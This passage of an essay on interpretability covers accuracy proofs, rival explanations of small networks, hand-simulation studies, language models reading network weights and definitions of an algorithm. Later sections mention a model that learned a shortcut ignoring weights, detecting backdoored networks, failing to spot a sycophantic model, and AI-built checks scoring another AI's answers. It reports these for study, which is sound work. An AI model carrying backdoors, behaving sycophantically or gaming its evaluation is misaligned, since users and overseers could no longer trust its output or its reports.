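score of each number ← its share
answer ← the number with the highest score
```

For the list 9, 5, 8, 3, the 9 gets about 77% of the attention and the 8 gets 22%, so the answer is 9. The real networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, but this matters only for the very few lists where all four numbers are that small.

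A proof here consists of a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the figure can't exceed the true accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million lists gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation of its algorithm lets the program check fewer lists. Attention produces a weighted average, so if filling the remaining places in a list with 5s can't make the answer wrong, and neither can filling them with 8s, then a mixture of the two can't either. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

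Faster proofs avoid checking even those three together. They rely on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, and they assume the worst case for everything else.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
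| The same, without averaging quantities that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and mostly gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the explanation more closely. We would hope to see this in a test of understanding, because a better explanation should make the proof shorter or the guarantee tighter.

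The main difficulty is that a proof must allow for the worst case of every small departure from the explanation. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the attention matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate.

A weaker option is to estimate the network's accuracy. For a similar transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers, Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, treated various quantities inside the network as independent and calculated that it would give the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, compared with a measured 0.99990. The method was less accurate when random noise was added to copies of the network's weights, overestimating the probability by 2.5 percentage points on average.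 Wu suspected that the method would also fail ARC's surprise accounting.

### Three accounts of one network

Proofs have helped resolve a disagreement about networks trained on group multiplication, a broad family of operations that includes modular addition. Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer to combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and doing two in a row has the same effect as a single reordering, which the network had to work out from the two.

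Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal. With ordinary 5-by-5 matrices, this sum is the number of objects that end up where they started, so the right answer scores 5 and wrong answers score at most 3. On their account, the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this one.

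*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) recreated the setup exactly but reached different conclusions. In their account, a neuron corresponds to a set of reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. The neuron is inactive when the correct answer is in that set, and otherwise it makes answers outside the set more likely. The network finds the answer by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

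Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly and leave out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how ReLUs multiply matrices. The elimination account was compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues looked at how the weights of different neurons were related and found a more complete procedure. For one common kind of matrix, it amounts to this, where y is the reordering done first and x the one done second:

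```
give each of the five places a fixed number
for every starting place j and every final place i:
    p ← the number of the place that y moves j to
    q ← the number of the place that x moves to i
    if q > p, subtract q − p from every answer that moves j to i
answer ← the candidate with the highest score
```

A simpler example has three places instead of five and uses the numbers 0, 1 and 3. If y swaps places 1 and 2 and x then swaps places 2 and 3, the right answer moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. This answer loses no points, while the other five candidates lose between 1 and 3 each.

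This always works if the numbers differ. When the right answer moves j to i, y moves j to the same place that x moves to i, so p equals q. For a wrong answer, the p's and q's are the same numbers paired differently, so at least one q must be larger than its p.

Both earlier accounts appear in these lines. The matrices describe how the places move, and each comparison of p and q is a neuron that does not activate when the right answer moves j to i. Five places give 25 comparisons, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. A circuit that uses a different kind of matrix of the same size needs at least 100, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues had seen networks learn that kind much less often.

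Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks and tried to turn the explanations into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs where the margin is larger than that distance. A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program compares it with the actual weights.

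The elimination account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of those networks departed from the explanation. Some, for instance, had no neuron for certain comparisons. The proofs therefore identified networks that the researchers didn't yet understand, even though all of them gave the right answers.

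A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic about the elimination account. Nor does a successful intervention confirm an explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that couldn't have been working by elimination. They conclude that a failed intervention is strong evidence against an explanation and a successful one is weaker evidence for it, whereas a successful proof is stronger evidence than a failed one.

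### Several algorithms can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one network would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits. One can compute XOR in many ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations.

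The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total. Two candidate algorithms also passed perfectly when tested by swapping internal values, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The typical number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

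XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. Each neuron therefore needs to take only a few distinct values, and many labels will fit them. A false explanation has more chances to fail on a task with thousands of inputs. But the problem isn't confined to logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

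Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the lack of a unique explanation. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in stricter tests that would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

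### When the translation does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to swapping tests. A network rarely dedicates a neuron to a quantity such as x + y, so researchers train a map from the network's activity to new coordinates, swap values there, and map back. The map is usually restricted to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network passes the test perfectly.

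A layer's activity usually still contains all the information about the input, so a flexible enough translation can recover the input, compute whatever the algorithm calls for, and write back activity that produces the desired output. The test then measures what the translation can do, and its result hardly depends on the network's own steps.

Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which can't do anything useful, and tested them on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm they tested for first determines the order of the names and then picks a name based on that order. The untrained models passed 100% of the swaps when the translation was flexible. When the translation was limited to rotations, the score came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

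The flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not a general way to read the model. One practical safeguard is therefore to test a translation on kinds of input it has never seen, though Sutter and colleagues don't think this resolves the dilemma. Rotations may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, and there is no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow.

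Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost anything can count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. They suggest choosing the class by asking which explanations generalise and help to predict what the system will do.

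One example is a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. Psychologists had proposed that people compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't find these steps in individual neurons or groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the coordinates of one layer. Rotations have worked for many other tasks too, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large language model that required anything more complicated. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do require something more complicated, so rotations are a reasonable starting point but won't always work.

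On their account, a network that follows a simple algorithm on all inputs but one is, strictly speaking, implementing a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simple algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as an error.

This reply seems right, but it means the claim "the network follows this algorithm" is incomplete unless researchers also state how they translated the network's activity and which inputs they tested. The objection is also weaker for programs like those of Huang and colleagues, which come largely from the transformer's own weights.

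### Judging a network by what it learns next

None of this distinguishes 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), because halving the first algorithm's intermediate value, 2x, and adding one gives the second's, x + 1, and any reasonable class of translations allows that. Morrison proposes defining the algorithm a network implements by how quickly the network learns other tasks, instead of looking for the steps inside it.

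Suppose a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10, and now has to learn 4x + 2 or 4x + 4:

| What the network implements | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | one (the 2 before x becomes 4) | two |
| 2(x + 1) | two, giving 4(x + ½) | one, giving 4(x + 1) |
| four memorised answers | four | four |

A network that implements 2x + 2 should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and one that implements 2(x + 1) should learn 4x + 4 faster. A network that has memorised the answers should learn both equally fast.

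Morrison trained two networks of the same design, with hidden layers of eight, four and eight neurons, from different random starting points. Once they had learned the original task, he retrained them on three pairs of new tasks: 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, 8x + 2 and 8x + 8, and 12x + 2 and 12x + 12. One network learned the second task faster in every pair, and the other learned the first task faster. Morrison concludes that the network that learned the second tasks faster doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse holds for the other network.

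The experiment shows that networks with the same behaviour can differ in a way that comparing their outputs would never reveal. But it covers only two networks, and learning speed could depend on things other than the algorithm, such as the size of the weights that training has to change. The inference is also tentative because other algorithms could predict the same preferences.

The definition has odd consequences, some of which Morrison openly accepts. It makes the algorithm a network implements depend on the network's learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to every swap and ablation, but they could implement different algorithms if their weights were updated by different rules. Morrison argues that this is less objectionable than it sounds. It does fit how people talk about skills, since someone who understands a method can usually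 adapt it faster than someone who has memorised the results.

Learning speed doesn't show where in the network each step happens, which is the larger drawback for anyone who wants pseudocode. If a network counts as implementing 2(x + 1) because it learns 4x + 4 quickly, a reader can predict how it will respond to further training, but not how it will respond to a change in a particular neuron's value.

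## Must a person be able to carry out the steps?

Swaps, proofs and retraining can all support a description that no person could carry out. One of the accuracy proofs by Gross and colleagues takes 34 million operations, which would take a person more than ten years. Whether that matters depends on why one wants a person to do the work.

### The clerk and the locked room

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on what such a person can do (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli 1989, *Turing and Post on Computability*). Turing imagines a clerk who writes symbols in the squares of a long paper tape and can take in only a few squares at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so comparing them takes several steps. The clerk has a limited number of "states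 of mind". The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, in which the clerk changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square.

Turing then replaces the clerk's state of mind with a written note. The clerk could stop after every step, forget everything and resume later, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to continue. For the two-state parity machine, the note would need only one word, "even" or "odd". Emil Post independently published a very similar analysis in the same year. His "worker" moves along a row of boxes, marking them, erasing marks and checking for marks according to a numbered list of directions.

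Neither of them set a time limit. Calculemus' *CT thesis* includes the condition that a human can carry out a mechanical procedure with paper and pencil "in practice or in principle". The forward pass of any trained network meets that condition, including GPT-2's, which would take a person nearly 80 years per token. The procedure must also demand no insight from the person, so Turing's clerk doesn't have to know what the calculation is for.

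The philosopher John Searle based a famous argument on a clerk of this kind. Researchers at Yale had written a program that answered questions about stories, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it came burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with such stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the stories are about.

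Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That dispute is about whether machines can understand, and pseudocode doesn't depend on its outcome. The critics grant in their reply that the man himself doesn't understand the stories. So a person can carry out every step of a procedure correctly and learn nothing about why it works. The same would probably be true of someone who spent 80 years computing one GPT-2 token.

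### A reasonable amount of time

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) adds a time limit. It calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits narrow its possible meanings to a range of several orders of magnitude. At ten seconds per operation, a person could do 360 operations in an hour and 720,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. The Clock algorithm's 2,200 operations are within that range, but GPT-2's 250 million are far outside it.

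Lipton also points out that a model's size and the work of running it can grow at different rates. A decision tree with 20 levels can contain more than a million tests, but any one input goes through only 20 of them. He thinks no type of model is simulatable by nature. A compact neural network could be easier to step through than a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs.

Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A test in a medical decision tree that checks whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150 would meet this requirement, for example. The program that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found in Casper's transformer is simulatable, since it needs only two additions and two comparisons. But it isn't decomposable, because nobody can explain the 452 entries in its lists.

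Researchers still use simulatability as a working criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. But according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is no standard way to measure simulatability. That paper's survey used multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the output of a linear model.

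### People running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had people run whole models themselves. They recruited 1,000 participants online, paid them $3.50 each, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

Each participant ran three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability) and a small neural network with three neurons in each hidden layer. Participants followed a flowchart for the tree and, for the other two, filled in a worksheet that spelled out every multiplication and addition. The inputs were two to five numbers with no real-world meaning, and the answer was always yes or no.

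Participants then saw a slightly different input and had to predict the model's answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would have been right half the time in both tasks.

| | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the effect of the change | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
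| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

A score of 60% is poor for a worksheet that requires only arithmetic. If the participants who didn't run the network properly were in effect guessing, only about one in five of all participants ran it properly.

The second task was even harder for the network, and the 54% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In one of the study's examples, the first input changed from −85 to −89 and the second stayed at −17. All three neurons in the second hidden layer had been at zero. A participant could have noticed that the change pushes two of them further below the point where they would switch on and doesn't affect the third, so the answer stays "no". Noticing this takes hardly any new arithmetic, but it requires some idea of how the layers fit together, which a person doesn't need in order to fill in a worksheet.

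Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs when it runs each model, including looking up values. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that people struggle above about 100 operations. But only the networks had counts that high, so the type of model could be the cause. Slack and colleagues summarise an earlier series of six studies with 900 participants, in which more complicated rules slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy.

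The participants were members of the public with a dull task and little reason to persist, so an expert would probably do better. But 100 operations is very few, and even the cleaned-up Clock algorithm needs more than 20 times that many.

People may be able to predict what a model will do without carrying out its steps. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment with over 2,100 responses in which people predicted a model's answers with and without explanations. Only some types of explanation helped. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, improved predictions for data in tables. An explanation that people find sensible doesn't necessarily help them predict the model's answers.

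### The case for running it by hand

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a high risk score from a computer model. The attorney may want to check that the score was calculated correctly and to argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. If the model is small enough to run on paper, the attorney can do both without trusting the company that sells it. Slack and colleagues argue that a model should be called locally interpretable, meaning understandable for a given input and others close to it, only if people can at least run it and foresee the effect of a small change.

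Working through a case by hand can also expose errors in the procedure. A few lines of work show that the extracted copying program fails on 1 3 1 4 and that OpenAI's bracket circuit gets long nested lists wrong. Both errors could go unnoticed even after thousands of correct answers.

But these discoveries came from short programs with named steps. Someone who computes a risk score on a worksheet can confirm that the company calculated it correctly but may not notice that the model is wrong, because following the steps exactly reproduces the model's mistakes.

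### Code that nobody runs by hand

Programmers read their software's structure, test it, step through parts of it in a debugger, and occasionally use a proof checker to confirm that it does what they intended, all without executing it by hand. Extracted programs can be examined in the same ways. Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs run in an ordinary debugger, and Michaud and colleagues proved their binary addition program correct for every pair of ten-bit numbers, which is over a million cases.

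The amount of work a program requires is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Finding the largest of a million numbers takes about a million comparisons, or nearly four months at ten seconds each, yet the method fits in one sentence. Running the 432-parameter network by hand takes only about 14 hours, but nobody can fully explain the network. Cyclomatic complexity, one measure programmers use, reflects this difference by counting the independent paths through a program, so a loop counts the same whether it runs ten times or a million.

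Filan's proposal for mechanistic transparency fits this view better than Lipton's definition, because Filan's one-hour limit applied to understanding each small piece, not to running the whole.

The comparison with ordinary software is limited, though, because people who write software choose names for its parts and can usually say what each part is for. In the programs that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted from transformers, about two thirds of the select instructions had no name, only a matrix of numbers. A computer can execute such a program and a debugger can display every value in it, but both were already possible with the original network.

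A sensible requirement is that a person can carry out any single step of the program, and the whole program on a small example. Requiring a person to run the whole program on a realistic input would be too strict. The seven-line copying program meets the requirement because a person can run it on a sequence of four tokens. If a program contains an unnamed matrix of 20,000 entries, it meets the requirement only if someone can say what the matrix does.

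### Letting language models do the reading

If a description is too long for people, another AI system could read it for them. In an early attempt in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps. GPT-4 first looked at texts that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to a text. Finally, a score measured how well these predictions matched the neuron's real activity. If the explanation is "words about weather" but the neuron also responds to "cold" in "cold call", the predictions miss this and the score drops.

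This is simulatability with a language model in place of the person, applied to one neuron at a time. In an announcement reposted by AI Singapore, OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested whether a neuron responded to all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether changing its activity had the effect the explanation implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. GPT-4 is long out of date, but predicting a neuron's activity differs from explaining its role whichever model is used.

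In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, and it correctly named the game as Breakout without using tools. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that a good human researcher could do the same. The prompt labelled the network's inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", so three lines of Python are enough to map each role's weights onto the screen. The agent's weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves in Breakout.

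*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews the released logs and finds some of the evidence much stronger than the rest. Astra correctly named four games and three shapes, but these are small samples. The stronger evidence is that it identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, and its choices exactly matched direct measurements. However, it failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

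Astra also found a direction in the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that made the model repeat itself endlessly. Removing this direction changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could run code and try the model on 50 practice problems. The repair is good evidence that Astra had found a real cause of the loops, but it is far from a full account of the model's algorithm.

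### Frogs in a satellite picture

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests whether such readings come from the weights or from memory. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all their weights as text, with no tools and no class names.

Claude correctly inferred from running averages that Ahmed had stopped training the classifiers after three updates. These averages start at 1, and each update removes a tenth of what remains of that starting value. An average near 0.729, which is 0.9 cubed, therefore suggests three updates.

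Claude did much worse at interpreting the numbers. CIFAR-10 is a well-known collection of pictures in ten classes, and its standard order puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new position but named the classes in the standard order, so it mislabeled automobile and truck as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong, although all 21 items that Ahmed's scripts checked in its answer matched the weights.

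Another classifier sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude noticed a green feature that favoured output 4. Claude was 70% confident that the images were photos of animals and concluded that output 4 meant "frog", when it actually meant "trees".

Searle's man has rules for handling symbols but no access to their meaning, whereas Claude had the numbers and filled in a meaning from familiar data. Claude's failure is more dangerous because the result reads like an explanation. Ahmed's evidence is limited, however, because he tested one model, mostly once per network, and never asked it to compute an output from a given input. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be beyond any reader. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) quotes another experimenter, Lex Toumbourou, who found that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better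 than Opus 5.5 on his own tests.

A language model can also learn to execute a network from its weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to simulate transformers of about 2,000 parameters. When it had to work through a network's MLP in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, because it had learned a shortcut that ignores the MLP's weights and scores 45.1% by itself. When it instead did one set of multiplications at a time, while ordinary code kept track of the order and handled the remaining steps, its accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. The language model was then working much like Turing's clerk, with the code supplying the note of instructions.

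Learning to execute networks didn't make a model better at diagnosing them overall. Kabra and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about a network's weights, and used the answers to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Given one network with a backdoor and one without, this model rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 81% of the time across four kinds of attack. A version that started from the trained simulator did so 73% of the time.

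### Who checks the reader?

The frog example shows that a reader's confidence can't replace a check. A second language model's assessment helps only if that model doesn't have the same tendencies as the first, and two models that have both encountered CIFAR-10 thousands of times may well make the same mistake. Ahmed's study relied on this kind of help. Claude Code, from the same company as the model he was testing, built the checks and assigned the scores, and no independent person rescored the answers.

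Some of those checks are still easy to trust. A few lines of code can check whether a quoted weight matches the file, and anyone can read and rerun them. Claims about Astra's copying heads are also easy to check, because researchers can measure the heads directly. When a language model proposes an algorithm, researchers can test the algorithm's predictions by swapping internal values or ablating parts of the network, regardless of how the model came up with it.

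A proof checker can be much simpler than whatever produced the proof. A false explanation couldn't inflate the guarantees for the group-multiplication networks, so a language model could supply the explanation for such a proof without anyone having to trust it. People would still have to understand what the proof establishes. For example, the proof for the binary addition program covers only the program, not the network.

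A proof about the weights alone would not have revealed the frog error, though, because the weights don't record what output 4 stands for. We can find that out by showing the network pictures of trees.

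## Does a very long extracted program still count as an algorithm?

A program's length matters less if computers can run and check it for us, but it may still affect whether the program deserves to be called an algorithm. Translating one small transformer exactly by the method of Huang, Bakalova and colleagues would produce a program of more than 16 million lines. Many people would hesitate to call that an algorithm, but it is hard to say which requirement it fails. The question is easier to answer for a short rule, a complete lookup table, and a decision tree that reproduces a network exactly.

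### A rule, a table and a tree

One example of a short rule is the four-line program that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network. It adds binary numbers of any length.

A lookup table for the same task lists every pair of numbers with its sum. For ten-bit numbers it has 1,048,576 rows, and each extra bit multiplies the number of rows by four. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had put every sensible conversation that fits into an hour in a table. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies could pass for a person's, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.

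Nobody could build a lookup table of all of GPT-2's answers. The model reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a table covering every text of that length would need about 10^4814 rows. The thought experiment is still useful because the table would match the network on every input without containing any method for working out the answers.

The tree comes from a result by Aytekin (2022). Any network whose neurons use a piecewise linear function, such as the ReLU, is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. The tree therefore tests the neurons one after another. For the six-weight network described at the start, it looks like this:

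```
if x > y:
    if y > 0, return x
    otherwise, return x − y
otherwise:
    if y > 0, return y
    otherwise, return 0
```

This is much easier to read than the weights. A reader can see that the network returns the larger number whenever y is positive, and why it returns 5 for the inputs 3 and −2.

A network with n neurons gives a tree n tests deep, according to *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), and every test can double the number of branches. A layer of 512 neurons could produce 2^512 branches, a number with 155 digits. Aytekin was therefore too optimistic about larger networks in concluding that networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of the black box is obsolete.

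Most of these branches are impossible because no input turns on that combination of neurons. If the layer reads only two numbers, each neuron splits the plane of possible inputs along one straight line, and 512 lines cut a plane into at most 131,329 pieces. With ten inputs, the limit rises above 10^20. Trees are therefore most practical for networks with few inputs, such as some that control machines. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a method for building them.

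In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster way to compute exact trees and extend the theory to recurrent and convolutional networks. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, since a single test can combine many inputs, and that image networks may still be too large for the method. As a remedy, they calculate from the tree how much each input contributes to the output, but this leaves out the steps of the computation.

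GPT-2 also can't be converted into an exact tree, because its GELU and softmax functions are curved. A tree can only approximate a curved function with many straight pieces, and Monke and colleagues warn that this can make the conversion infeasible.

### What the definitions require

The best-known definition of an algorithm comes from Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, whose first volume appeared in 1968. Knuth lists five properties. An algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, specifies each step precisely, has inputs (possibly none), has outputs, and uses only operations that a person could in principle do exactly with pencil and paper in a finite time. *What is an algorithm* (2024), from the British health policy think tank PHG Foundation, gives a similar list and uses the term "computational process" for a procedure that has the other properties but isn't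 finite.

None of Knuth's five properties of an algorithm limits the length of its text. Knuth added that a useful algorithm should take a reasonable number of steps. His example of one that doesn't was a procedure that determines whether White can always win at chess. It would take far too long to run, but he still called it an algorithm. The tree does fairly well on number of steps, since a tree with 10^20 branches may need only 512 tests for any one input.

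A finite text can fail to cover an unlimited set of inputs. The four-line program can add binary numbers of any length, but no finite table can. A table, or a tree with a fixed number of inputs, is therefore incomplete if the task is to add any two binary numbers, though either is enough if the task is to add two ten-bit numbers. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so its set of possible inputs is finite and this objection wouldn't rule out a table for it.

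In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), the computer scientist Robin Hill starts from how people in the field name, teach and use algorithms. Hill describes an algorithm as a finite, abstract structure of several steps that tells someone what to do, requires no judgement to follow, and achieves a given purpose under given conditions.

A table fails this definition because a list of answers contains no instructions. We could add the instruction "find the input and return the entry next to it", but that is a single step, and it is the same for every table. The tree has a structure of steps, so it passes if it has a purpose. Hill requires people to know the purpose in advance rather than infer it from what the procedure does. A tree made from a digit classifier meets this condition because someone chose the task. A circuit that researchers find inside a language model may not, since they often have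 to guess what it is for.

People disagree about whether an algorithm needs a purpose. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) asks whether an algorithm can be described entirely by its internal operations or whether the description must also mention its purpose in the world. For the satellite image classifier, a description of the internal operations alone would omit that output 4 means "trees", because the weights don't record it.

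Hill also wouldn't call a flight simulator or a shop's complete sales system an algorithm, because such systems are too complex and run continuously, though they contain many algorithms. This is the closest any of these definitions comes to limiting an algorithm's size. It seems sensible to describe a complete program for a language model in the same way, as a system that contains many algorithms.

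The logician Yuri Gurevich, in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), gives a more formal definition with three postulates:

1. An algorithm has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next.
2. Each state is a structure in the sense of mathematical logic, which means a collection of objects with functions and relations defined on them.
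3. Each step examines and changes only a bounded part of the state. The bound can depend on the algorithm but not on the input.

The third postulate rules out "check whether the string contains a b" as a single step, because the string could be any length. It allows checking one letter per step. Gurevich (2025) recalls in *Basic interactive algorithms* that the first two postulates occurred to him right away, but the third took years.

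Gurevich proved that an abstract state machine can simulate, step for step, anything that satisfies the postulates. Such a machine is a program built from assignments, if-then tests and a limited number of simultaneous actions. According to *Exact Exploration* (2024), all models of effective sequential computation satisfy the postulates, as do geometric constructions with compass and straightedge.

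Length doesn't matter under Gurevich's definition either, so the tree and the table both qualify. He assumes only that some finite text can explain the algorithm. He doesn't require the algorithm to stop, so a program that lists prime numbers forever is an algorithm by his definition but not by Knuth's. Even an infinite table could satisfy his three postulates if it were part of the starting state. Gurevich and Nachum Dershowitz later excluded such cases by adding a fourth postulate, which requires the starting state to be bare.

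| | Short rule | Complete table | Exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth | passes | passes if the set of inputs is finite | passes if the number of inputs is fixed |
| Hill | passes | fails, because it has no structure of steps | passes if it has a known purpose and isn't too complex |
| Gurevich | passes | passes | passes |

### When are two programs the same algorithm?

The 16-million-line translation shrank to three lines. Perhaps the long program and the short one express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

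One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest whole number that divides two others. Euclid's own version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 100 and 8, this takes 13 subtractions and gives 4. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, which takes only two divisions. It is faster, but a child who can subtract but not yet divide could use only the older version. Most mathematicians would still call both Euclid's algorithm.

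The answer can also depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program produces a long text that a second program reads. A computer can store the whole text, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. These are different algorithms on a small device, but the choice between them may be a minor detail on a large computer.

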